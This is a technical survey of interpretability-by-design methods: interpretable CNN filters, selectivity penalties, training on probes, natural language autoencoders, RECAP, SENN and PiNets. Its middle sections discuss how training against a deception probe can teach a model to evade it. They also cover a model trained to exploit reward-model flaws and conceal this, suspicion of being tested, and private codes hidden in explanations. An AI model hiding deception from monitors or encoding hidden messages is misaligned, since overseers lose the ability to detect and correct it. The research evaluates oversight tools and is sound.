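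The filter loss compares each feature map with a set of templates. A 14 × 14 grid has 196 positive templates, one for each cell. Each positive template peaks at its own cell, stays positive up to three cells away, and is negative beyond that. One more template is negative everywhere. Training first assigns each filter to the category whose images activate it most. When an image belongs to that category, the target is the positive template centred on the filter's strongest response. For any other image, the target is the negative template, which the filter matches best when it does not activate.

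The fit between a map and a template is the sum of the products of their values, so activity near the template's centre raises the fit and activity far from it lowers the fit. The loss is the negative of the mutual information between maps and templates, a measure of how much the map reveals about which template applies. Zhang and colleagues show that lowering this loss reduces uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the filter's category and about where the part is in the image. The loss penalises a filter that responds to the same shape in several places. Zhang and colleagues assume that such shapes are usually textures rather than parts.

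The design also changes how the network computes its answer. On every input, the network multiplies the feature map by the template centred on the strongest response and sets negative results to zero. This mask erases activity more than three cells from the centre.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a filter's active region overlapped a labelled part of the animal, such as the head, by at least a fifth of their combined area. For networks that recognise one kind of animal, the average score rose from 0.495 to 0.770 in VGG-16 and from 0.348 to 0.654 in AlexNet, two standard architectures. They computed these scores after applying the mask, so the mask may account for some of the gain. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 95.4% on this task, but rose from 89.7% to 91.6% when it had to distinguish six kinds of animal.

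### What a penalty guarantees on a new input

After training, deleting the decision tree or the clinical model changes no predictions, but deleting one of Zhang and colleagues' filters can change many, because later layers compute the answer from its feature map. A penalty that appears only in the loss can therefore shape parts of the network that produce the output.

The loss does not guarantee that those parts meet the criterion on a new image, because it rewards a good fit on average over the training images and is not computed once the network is trained. VGG-16's score of 0.770 means that, for an average filter, the active region missed its best-matching part in about 23% of the test images that contained the part. The filter still contributed to the network's answer on those images, so someone who had labelled it "head" would have been wrong about what the network was using, and the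 output would not have revealed the mistake.

The network applies the mask to every input, which guarantees that no filter can pass on activity from two distant places at once. But the mask does not distinguish heads from legs, and the network applies a positive template even to animals outside the filter's category. Only the loss encourages the filter to find the right part and to stay inactive on other animals.

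The outside models have a practical advantage because a hospital could run the clinical model beside the network and flag patients for whom the two predict very different risks. Zhang and colleagues' method offers no such check unless someone also builds a detector for animal parts.

### Readable units and useful units

Even a filter that always met the criterion might not be a good way to solve the task. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested this in *Selectivity considered harmful* by studying *class selectivity*, the tendency of a unit to respond to one class more than to others. Researchers often use it to describe what a unit does, for example by calling it a "cat neuron". If a unit's average activation is 3 for its favourite class and 1 for the rest, its selectivity is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. Scores range from 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class to 1 for a unit that responds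 to only one.

Earlier studies mostly deleted selective units from trained networks. That method can mislead, because other units may carry the same information, and it cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos instead added the average selectivity to the loss, with a negative or positive weight, and trained 20 networks for most settings.

A ResNet18 network trained on small photographs learned an average selectivity of 0.35 and classified 51.6% of the test images correctly. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%. At 0.12, about a third of the original selectivity, accuracy was no different from the original. A loss term that rewarded selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest weight tested, and at the largest weight accuracy fell to about 25%. On a second dataset, a smaller network lost only about two percentage points of accuracy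 when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20.

The networks might have kept the same selectivity in combinations of units, which the penalty didn't measure. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective weighted sums of units, and found that these had become less selective too.

Leavitt and Morcos found in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) that reducing class selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images from 13.5% to 17%. But the less selective networks were more likely to misclassify images with small changes designed to cause errors.

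Meta AI (2020) asked whether studying selective units to understand a network is like studying a car's exhaust to learn how the car moves, since exhaust goes with speed but doesn't propel the car. The experiments show only that a network can do without selective units. A network trained to avoid them may work differently from an ordinary one, where such units may still contribute much to the output. Leavitt and Morcos also warn that their results cover only convolutional networks that classify images, and that the selectivity index gives a low score to a unit with a little information about many classes.

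These results seem to conflict with the improved accuracy on six kinds of animal, since the filter loss also pushes filters towards a single class. Zhang and colleagues changed only the top of each network and used far fewer classes. They also added a convolutional layer, so the loss may not account for all of the improvement.

### Training on a readout

A *readout* is any measurement of a network's internal values meant to reveal a property to people. In language models it is often a *probe*, a small classifier that detects a property such as deception from the hidden values. Developers could penalise a model whenever the probe detects deception, but the penalty can fall either because the model deceives less or because its hidden values have changed in a way that makes the probe less informative. Training rewards both outcomes equally, and the developers may no longer be able to use the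 probe to tell which one occurred.

Steven Byrnes's essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes two versions of this objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", and Zvi Mowshowitz in 2025 called training on interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique". Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with both about the straightforward version of this training for language models, unless interpretability tools become good enough to catch every problematic thought, which he thinks is unlikely.

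His defence concerns a different arrangement, which he believes the human brain uses. People feel good when they believe that a distant friend is happy, so something in the brain must read beliefs and turn them into reward. In his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. Reward changes desires, while beliefs are still updated according to whether predictions come true, so reward puts no direct pressure on the beliefs being read. An artificial system could have the same protection if the reward from such a readout updated only the parts that choose actions.

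Byrnes weakened this claim on 13 February 2026, acknowledging that if a deceptive plan the readout misses arises by chance, the reward can still make it more frequent. He maintains that the reward would not directly create such a plan, and he considers the approach worth studying but not a solution. It also isn't clear how to build a language model with separate beliefs and desires, since ordinary training adjusts all the weights together.

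Some developers use a cruder separation, applying the readout to a frozen copy of the model that training cannot alter. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) does this to train a model that writes practice tasks. A probe on the frozen copy scores each task, so the score depends only on the task's text. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares this kind of reward with training directly through a probe. Direct training changed the internal values so much that a low loss was no longer good evidence of improvement. With the frozen copy, the overall size of the values in a Llama model stayed within 3% of the original, although a Mistral model became harder to monitor in its last layers. Even with the frozen copy, long training turned the answers into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still scored well because they were harmless.

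A readout is not guaranteed to survive training that never uses it, either. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models on logic problems, sometimes rewarding them for bluffing. In one setting, a probe fitted before this training still identified the true answer after the models had stopped giving it. But *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a result from Taufeeque and colleagues, whose probes fell to an average score of 0.376 on unfamiliar material after training that never used them. Guessing would score 0.5. The same paper suggests that some of these failures come from the examples used to train the probe. In one case, probes fitted only on compliant contexts scored near zero, while a probe fitted on both compliant and deceptive contexts separated true from false perfectly.

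The dispute became more practical when the company Goodfire proposed using interpretability tools to guide training. Goodfire's *intentional design* describes current practice as expensive guesswork, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the setup and start again. It argues for feedback during training instead. Critics answered that interpretability is most valuable as a held-out test that plays no part in training.

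*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends this research but does not yet recommend using the methods on leading models. It argues that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that whether model internals are a worse stand-in than outputs is an empirical question. It describes refitting a probe throughout training as riskier than keeping it fixed. Developers can probably fit a new probe after training with a fixed one, but repeated refitting may produce a model that no probe can read. The essay also argues that using a probe to improve coding style would probably do less harm than using one to suppress deception, because auditors are much more likely to need a working deception probe later.

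## Natural language autoencoders: written explanations tested by reconstruction

A probe tests only for what its designer chose in advance. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) produces a short English text about a language model's hidden values, so nobody has to specify what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at the AI company Anthropic and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses three models. The target is the language model researchers want to understand, and its weights stay fixed. The *verbaliser* receives one activation, the list of hidden values at one layer and one position in the text, and generates an explanation of it. The *reconstructor* receives only this explanation and is used to rebuild the activation. The method scores an explanation by how closely the rebuilt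 activation matches the original.

### Training the verbaliser and the reconstructor

Both models start as copies of the target, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. If h is the activation, scaled to length 1, and z is the text that the verbaliser writes about it, training minimises the average of

‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with a smaller reconstruction error more likely. A penalty also limits how far the verbaliser drifts from its starting point.

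This error term doesn't require z to be true, or even to be English. In some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a supervised stage at the start of training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and describes what a language model might be attending to at the end of each one, and both of the autoencoder's models train on these descriptions paired with the target's activations. Opus 4.5 never sees the activations, so the verbaliser begins by imitating educated guesses. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

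The *fraction of variance explained* (FVE) measures reconstruction quality. If guessing the average activation every time gives a mean squared error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error is 0.2, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the supervised stage, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The main experiments used Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic also released NLAs for open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

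### Strong for the reconstruction, post-hoc for the target

The text is the only route from the activation to its reconstruction, so for that output a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a strong design without a side channel. But people read the text to learn about the target model, which computes its answers without it. For the target model, the text is a post-hoc explanation. It doesn't even qualify as a weak design, because training the NLA doesn't change the target model's weights. Denamganaï (2026) makes the same point in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* when comparing these texts with a model's written reasoning, writing that an NLA explanation "never influences what the monitored model does".

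Researchers can still use the reconstructor to test interventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the target's activation. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and it may simply have promoted the word "mouse".

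A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a reward function that favoured even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common, and was more effective than a random change of the same kind. This is decent evidence that the target's activation contained something like the edited claim and that its answer depended on it. It doesn't show that the rest of the explanation is true, because a false sentence that appears in both versions mostly cancels out when one reconstruction is subtracted from the other.

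### Checks on whether the text is true

Nobody knows the full content of an activation, so the other checks are indirect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the explanations by paraphrasing them, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the explanations' ordinary meaning.

The researchers also checked the explanations' claims about the input text, which can be verified by reading it. A substantial share of these claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training. On a passage about Korean history, for example, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction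 more on average than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

Claims about what the target believes, such as whether it suspects that it is being tested, are harder to check, and they are the main reason to want an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared test transcripts with real use, pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. The explanations generally mentioned testing more or less often as expected, even where the model's output never mentioned it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the explanations showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in less than 1% of real conversations. A transcript was counted if any one of 50 sampled explanations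 mentioned a test. Because this rule is arbitrary, the percentages are better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often the model suspects a test.

The most practical check was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the reward models used to train it, and to conceal this. An automated auditor without access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% without one. The auditor usually failed even with an NLA, but a tool that occasionally leads to the right hypothesis can be useful if other methods can confirm it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs this way.

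### What reconstruction leaves open

Reconstruction has much the same weakness as fidelity in FLINT. Šekrst and Geld call it a gap between identifying and describing. A text can identify the right activation while being wrong about what that activation does, just as "the doctor in the corner" can identify the right guest even if she is really a dentist.

Denamganaï proves a related point. Suppose the verbaliser of any NLA swaps two words, say "trademark" and "copyright", wherever it writes them, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it starts. The reconstructor then works from the same text as before, so the reconstructions and any scores based on them don't change. But a human reader now reads that a conversation about trademarks was about copyright. The same argument works for any reversible change of wording, so no reconstruction score can guarantee that the text means what it appears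 to mean.

The proof doesn't show that trained NLAs make such swaps, and the supervised stage should discourage them. But Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that shows how little the score constrains the content. They trained one NLA from a starting point that produced implausible explanations. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a standard NLA, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard NLA's.

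### Gist without facts, and private codes

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether reconstructions depend on individual claims in the explanations. The audit used 1,517 specific claims from explanations by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative and left the rest of the text unchanged. A claim counted as *grounded* if replacing it lowered the reconstruction score by more than a threshold.

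The original explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At a threshold of 0.05, 2.1% of the claims were grounded, and at 0.02, 4.2% were. Paraphrasing an explanation preserved 89% of its score, but masking its content words left 4%. The reconstructor was therefore using the general meaning of the words and hardly any specific facts.

A true claim can also make little difference to the reconstruction, so this does not mean that 98% of the claims were false. Dingeto treats the figure as a lower bound, because a control test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Many of the missing facts may not have been in the activation, since linear probes recovered specific facts about a third as well as they recovered the gist.

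To distinguish missing information from misreported information, Dingeto built small language models that read templated stories. Each story names a person, a place and an object before the point where the activation is taken, and an activity and an ending after it. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the explanation placed her at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94. Changing the false word "mirror" to another object lowered the score by 0.11, while changing the true name "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01. The verbaliser and reconstructor evidently used "mirror" to encode something other than a mirror.

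Such *private codes* appeared in all five standard training runs. A reconstructor trained separately did not share them. With it, the share of coded claims that counted as grounded fell from between 53% and 89% to between 8% and 23%, while true claims remained grounded. (Codes can also hide in which words a model selects from its input, a problem for the rationale selectors discussed later.)

These codes come from toy models, and the evidence from released NLAs is mixed. Denamganaï replaced the Qwen NLA's reconstructor with Gemma's and found no loss in how well the NLA distinguished true accounts from false ones. The reverse swap lowered the Gemma NLA's score by 12 percentage points on the measure described below, but only when the true account kept its original wording.

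### Replications

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. As reconstruction improved, the explanations became more useful, but false or unsupported claims also became more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of such claims stayed flat. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released, the source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of claims. A judge who saw only the explanation could still pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. The error rates may be somewhat too high, since a correct claim about what the model expects next might have no support in the text so far.

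Denamganaï tested whether a reader could use the explanations to pick the true account of a conversation from similar accounts that each changed one or two facts. The accounts alone sometimes reveal the answer, so the score measures how much the evidence improves on that baseline, as a share of the largest possible improvement. A language model scored 92% to 100% when it read the transcript. With only the NLA explanation, it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, although it could usually tell which of several different conversations an explanation came from.

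A transcript monitor could do that job without an NLA. The harder test was to detect whether a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer, which can't be determined from the transcript. Denamganaï checked this by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe found this information in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* similarly concludes that an NLA may mention an influence without reporting whether it changed the outcome. This is probably the most serious failure so far for anyone who wants to know why a model gave an answer.

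Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a more encouraging result with Qwen3-8B. They asked the model for a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essayist's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the original text. The explanations can't contain more information about the author than the text, but they can make that information easier to use. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the benefit may shrink with more capable readers.

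Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make an NLA less useful. All their scores rose in the first 100 steps, but the scores for identifying a book's period and for revealing the method behind a mathematical answer later fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. This is a reason not to choose an NLA by its FVE. The choice matters in practice because, they report, auditors commonly use NLAs to examine models before release.

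### Changing the explainer's reward

One remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing did this in a short final phase of training, using a language model as the judge, and the explanations became substantially more accurate about the text. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. The judge can check only claims about the text, so it isn't clear how much the reward improves claims about the target's beliefs.

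Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. They show that for activations of length 1, the lowest possible average error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of all the activations that would receive the same explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, so the lowest error is 2, the same as with no explanation. Ordinary training therefore doesn't reward the explanation, even though it is correct and useful.

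Their version, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the text and a noisy copy of the activation, and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. The word "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out up and down when the noisy copy leaves them possible. Compared with their standard NLAs, Flow-NLA reduced the share of false or unsupported claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen and from 78% to 61% for Gemma, with roughly the same usefulness, though most claims still failed the check.

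### RECAP: training the explained model

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims and found no improvement in the claim-by-claim audit. Training the target to make its activations resemble their own reconstructions was worse, because it erased details that the reconstructions lacked. The remedy that worked, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), also trains the target, but towards facts from outside it. Small linear modules called heads read the hidden values at one layer and predict chosen facts about the text, such as which of 64 common words appeared recently. Training minimises

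language-modelling loss + w × head loss

over the weights of both the target and the heads. The target's output doesn't use the heads' predictions, so RECAP is a weak design for language models. Training *on a readout* can teach a model to hide a property from a probe, but here the pressure is in the opposite direction, since the target lowers the head loss by making the chosen facts easier to read.

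In the template stories, explanations from new NLAs trained on RECAP models named the person, place and object correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. Language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. In one run, 733 of the 1,200 claims about these details from an ordinary model's NLA were false, while none from the RECAP model's NLA were. But the RECAP model's NLA still made up the activity and the ending, which the model had not yet processed when the activation was taken, and 706 of 800 such claims were false.

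The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. Of the words that the NLA listed as recent, 44% were recent, compared with 6% without RECAP. Most of its claims were still false, even about content that training had singled out. Newly fitted probes did much better. Given one true and one false claim from the NLA, a probe ranked the true one higher about 97% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. The probe is therefore more reliable for these facts and can be used to check the NLA's prose.

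Dingeto also tested an adversary that replaces a true word in an explanation with the false one that best preserves the reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the score penalty that a random false word would cause. The RECAP probe still ranked true words above these false ones 95% of the time, while the probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen list.

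Another limit of RECAP is that its constraint is part of the loss, and such constraints encourage a property without guaranteeing it, as Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) note in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. With 512 chosen words, one version of the heads reached a low loss by always predicting "absent", and a new probe could then read nothing. Giving rare words more weight fixed this, but worsened the model's performance by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, compared with about 0.01 for 64 words. The benefit also fades if training continues without the heads. After 2,000 such steps, the probes on the RECAP model were barely better than those on the ordinary one, although applying the head loss at every tenth step preserved most of the gain.

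RECAP's more basic limit is that it shows what an activation stores, not what the model uses. When Dingeto altered the chosen content in the activation, the model's behaviour changed by only about 0.003. The experiments also cover only toy models and one small language model, mostly with a single run per setting, so it is unknown whether the method would work on models as large as those auditors examine with NLAs.

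## Self-explaining networks and PiNets: the explanation is part of the sum

RECAP makes chosen facts easier to read in a model's hidden values, but the model can still compute its answer without using those facts. A designer can avoid this by computing the answer from the readable values. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) does this with the *self-explaining neural network* (SENN), whose last step is a short sum that anyone can check. PiNets (pointwise-interpretable networks), a 2026 design by Lobet and Chiaromonte, keep the sum but change what goes into it.

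### Linear regression with changing coefficients

Linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think people can read it because the inputs are things that someone has measured, each coefficient shows how strongly its input pushes the prediction up or down, and addition keeps the contributions separate. They then make the model more flexible. A neural network chooses new coefficients for every input, and another network replaces raw inputs, such as pixels, with a short list of concept values. With k concepts, the output is

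f(x) = θ(x)₁h(x)₁ + … + θ(x)ₖh(x)ₖ

where h(x) are the concept values and θ(x) are the coefficients. Together they make up the explanation. The idea has a precedent in statistics, and the survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) relates SENN to an older family called varying-coefficient models.

The network learns its concepts without labels. As in FLINT, a decoder has to rebuild the input from them, and a sparsity penalty keeps most of them near zero for any one input. People then interpret a concept by looking at the training examples in which it is largest. Instead of learned concepts, the designer can also use features chosen by experts, or the raw inputs.

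SENN has no side channel if the readable component includes both the concepts and the coefficients. If it includes only the concepts, the coefficients are a side channel, because the network that produces them receives the whole input.

### An exact breakdown that does not predict edits

Suppose a network computes a photograph's "waterbird" score from two concepts. "Webbed feet" has the value 0.9 and the coefficient 2, and "hooked beak" has the value 0.2 and the coefficient −1. The contributions are 1.8 and −0.2, so the score is 1.6. These contributions add up exactly to the score that the network uses, whereas FLINT's relevance scores describe the interpreter's score rather than the classifier's.

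If we set the webbed-feet concept's value to zero just before the sum, the score becomes −0.2. If we instead edit the feet out of the photograph, the coefficient network receives a different image and may produce different coefficients, so the score may not be −0.2.

| Change | Concept values | Coefficients | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 and 0.2 | 2 and −1 | 1.6 |
| Set the first value to 0 before the sum | 0 and 0.2 | 2 and −1 | −0.2 |
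| Edit the feet out of the photograph | 0 and 0.2 | 1.5 and 3 | 0.6 |

In the last row the score falls by 1.0, but the breakdown attributed 1.8 to the feet. Someone who asks "would the answer change if this bird had no webbed feet?" needs the result in the last row, which the breakdown doesn't provide.

The breakdown isn't unique either. With the same concept values, the coefficients 0 and 8 also give 1.6, and so do about 1.78 and 0. Training a network only to produce correct scores doesn't favour one pair over another, so the network could attribute all of the score to the beak or none of it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints the model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep neural network.

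### What the stability penalty measures

Their constraint is a penalty on unstable coefficients. When the input changes slightly, the score changes for two reasons, because the concept values move and because the coefficients move. The product rule separates the two effects:

slope of f = Σ θᵢ × (slope of hᵢ) + Σ hᵢ × (slope of θᵢ)

The penalty is the size of the second sum. If it is zero, the network responds to tiny changes as though its coefficients were fixed. If an edit lowers "webbed feet" from 0.9 to 0.88 and the coefficients stay fixed, the score falls by 0.04. If the edit also lowers the first coefficient from 2 to 1.95, the score becomes 1.95 × 0.88 − 0.2 = 1.516, a fall of 0.084, which is more than twice as large. The penalty discourages such shifts, as well as arbitrary splits such as 0 and 8 that don't match the true local slopes.

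But the penalty applies to small changes, and removing the feet is a large one. The penalty also multiplies each coefficient's slope by the concept's value, so the coefficient of an absent concept can change without being penalized.

Even a penalty of zero may not show that a network is readable. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) explains that for a given input such a network reduces to a linear model, whose coefficients come from multiplying the weights along the active paths. These coefficients stay constant until some unit switches on or off. If we treated them as θ(x), with the pixels as concepts, the penalty would be zero at almost every image. That wouldn't make the network readable, because the coefficients may jump after a very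 small change to the image.

### The 2018 experiments

SENN lost little accuracy on simple tasks. On handwritten digits, it classified 99.11% of test images correctly without the stability penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tried. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores, it reached 82.02%, against 78.54% for logistic regression. On the CIFAR10 photographs, it reached 78.56%. The self-explaining network in the later comparison by Parekh and colleagues scored about the same, and FLINT's classifier did better.

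Some learned concepts were recognisable. One digit concept seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s. The CIFAR10 concepts mostly reflected dominant colours and patterns. When SENN mistook a deer for a ship, its explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer".

To test stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola changed an input slightly and divided the change in the explanation by the change in the input. For a noisy image of a 7 on their poster, this ratio was 0.01 for SENN and between 0.91 and 6.23 for six post-hoc methods. The comparison favours SENN because only its coefficients counted as the explanation, and the test divided by the change in its concept values rather than in the pixels. In an example from COMPAS, two people differed only in their recorded race, and a SENN trained with the penalty explained their scores more consistently than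 one trained without it. Stronger penalties generally reduced accuracy somewhat, although moderate ones often improved it.

Their faithfulness test is less informative. It removes a feature by setting its coefficient to zero and checks whether features with large coefficients cause large falls in the predicted probability. Because the other coefficients stay fixed, removing feature i lowers the score by exactly θᵢhᵢ, so a good correlation between coefficients and falls in probability follows largely from arithmetic. The test corresponds to the second row of the table above, while a user's question about a different input corresponds to the third.

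### Stable coefficients, unstable concepts

The penalty leaves the concept values unconstrained, and Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) exploited this in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on handwritten digits, then found small pixel changes to an image of a 9 that brought its concept values close to those of a 2 while the network still classified it as a 9. Across the test set, an altered image's concept values were typically closer to those of some other digit than the concept values of two unaltered images of the same digit were to each other.

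SENN's own stability measure cannot detect this attack, because it divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the concepts. The coefficients hardly changed and the concepts changed a lot, so the ratio is small and the explanation counts as stable.

Zheng and colleagues had expected the coefficients to respond as though the image showed a 2, and they don't explain why this didn't happen. The coefficients may have carried much of the information about the digit. If the concept values of a 2, combined with the coefficients of a 9, still add up to "9", someone reading the concepts sees the less important half of the calculation. This is an inference from one illustrated case, but it fits the concern about a side channel.

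Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, which compares an image with learned example digits, called prototypes, and applies fixed coefficients to the distances. These coefficients are perfectly stable by SENN's measure. Before the attack, one image of a 2 was closest to a prototype of a 2, at a distance of 0.23. Afterwards it was closest to a prototype of a 0, at 0.94, though the network still classified it as a 2. They suggest training the concept encoder on such attacks or adding a stability constraint for the concepts.

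### Why the explanation should come first

Lobet and Chiaromonte instead start by objecting that most explanations have no definite connection to the calculation they are meant to describe. When inputs are correlated, a post-hoc tool such as LIME or SHAP may find several ways to divide credit among them that fit the model's answers equally well. The model may also have computed nothing that corresponds to such a division, in which case there is no true value to estimate.

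Moving the explainer inside the network doesn't solve this if the network still computes its answer without the explanation, as FLINT does. An explanation that feeds into the answer can also be hard to interpret if many layers of processing separate the two.

Lobet and Chiaromonte therefore require *immediate precedence*: the model must produce the explanation before the prediction and use it directly, through a simple operation. They define an aligned explanation with the equation

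y = g(π, z)

Here z is a set of features with unambiguous meanings, π assigns a score to each feature, and g is a simple function such as a sum. If the model computes its answer this way, π is the explanation, and nobody has to estimate it.

An ordinary network already comes close. Its last layer usually computes a weighted sum, y = a + Σ πᵢhᵢ(x), so the weights are used immediately. The trouble is that nobody can read the hidden features h(x). One remedy is to learn readable features. PiNets instead let the designer choose the features and put the complexity into the coefficients:

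y = a + Σ π(x)∘z

The symbol ∘ means multiplying matching entries. For an image classifier, z can be the pixels, and π(x) is a map of the same size that assigns a coefficient to each pixel. An encoder and a decoder, both neural networks, produce the map. Lobet and Chiaromonte call the multiplication by z a "second look", because the network uses the image once to compute the coefficients and again to multiply them by the pixels.

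Immediate precedence excludes the linear rewriting of a ReLU network, whose coefficients appear only when someone collapses all the layers into one formula. Lobet and Chiaromonte exclude B-cos networks, another design with a linear summary, for the same reason. In a PiNet, by contrast, π(x) is an actual layer of values, so a tester can adjust one coefficient and know exactly how the score will change, and a developer can train the coefficients directly.

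### Four criteria for a faithful explanation

Lobet and Chiaromonte combine alignment with three other criteria, because alignment alone doesn't make an explanation good. In their example, the model assigns the label "cat" to a photograph of a cat beside a litter box.

An explanation is *meaningful* if it picks out the relevant signal. When the prediction is "cat", it should highlight the cat and leave out the litter box, even though litter boxes often appear with cats. An explanation is *aligned* if it reflects how the model made the prediction. If the model used the back half of the cat, an explanation that highlights the front half is meaningful but misaligned.

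An explanation is *sufficient* if the model can recover its prediction from the highlighted parts alone. To test this, one multiplies the image by the explanation map and feeds the result back into the model. In an image of a cat, the head may be sufficient even if it leaves out other relevant parts, while the tail alone may not be enough.

An explanation is *robust* if it does not depend heavily on context it leaves out. This criterion matters most for PiNets. Suppose a map assigns contributions of 4 to the cat and 0 to the litter box, and the constant a is −3. The score is 1, so the answer is "cat". If someone paints over the litter box, the coefficient network loses a clue that a cat is nearby, and the contributions from the cat's pixels fall to 2.5. The score becomes −0.5 and the answer changes. The answer therefore depended on the litter box even though the map gave it a contribution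 of 0.

Lobet and Chiaromonte address this by training with recursive feedback. The network computes a map, multiplies the image by it, and computes a second map from the filtered image. A loss penalises differences between the two maps. If the first map masked out a litter box that the network relied on, the second would probably look different, so the loss would discourage that reliance.

### ToyShapes

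Nobody knows the ideal explanation for most real photographs, so Lobet and Chiaromonte built ToyShapes, a dataset where it is known. Each image has four quadrants that may contain a square, a triangle or a circle, in varying sizes and shades of grey. About a quarter of the shapes are outlines. The network has to decide whether the image contains at least one triangle, so a meaningful map should highlight the triangles' pixels.

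A map's score is the product of two averages: its value on triangle pixels, and one minus its value on all other pixels. A map that averages 0.9 on the triangles and 0.2 elsewhere scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A uniform grey map, which doesn't indicate where the triangles are, scores at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The baseline was Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that uses gradients to map the regions that support a class. Thirty networks of each kind were trained, each time with new starting weights and 1,000 new images, 200 of them for validation. The networks had to classify at least 98% of the validation images correctly. The maps were compared on 1,000 further images and scored both unaltered and after conversion to black and white at the best possible threshold.

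- PiNets with a crude decoder classified accurately, but their maps located the triangles poorly.
- A better decoder produced much better maps. Multiplying by the pixels, rather than just adding up the coefficients, made their quality more consistent from one training run to the next.
- With recursive feedback, or when the researchers averaged ten PiNets, the maps were about as good as Grad-CAM's at the best threshold. Without a threshold, most versions of PiNet beat Grad-CAM.
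- Showing the network 25 correct maps during training, alongside 800 ordinary labels, brought the maps close to perfect.

Averaging usually makes models harder to read, as when a random forest combines many decision trees. But an average of PiNets is still a single weighted sum, with averaged coefficients, so it is as readable as one PiNet.
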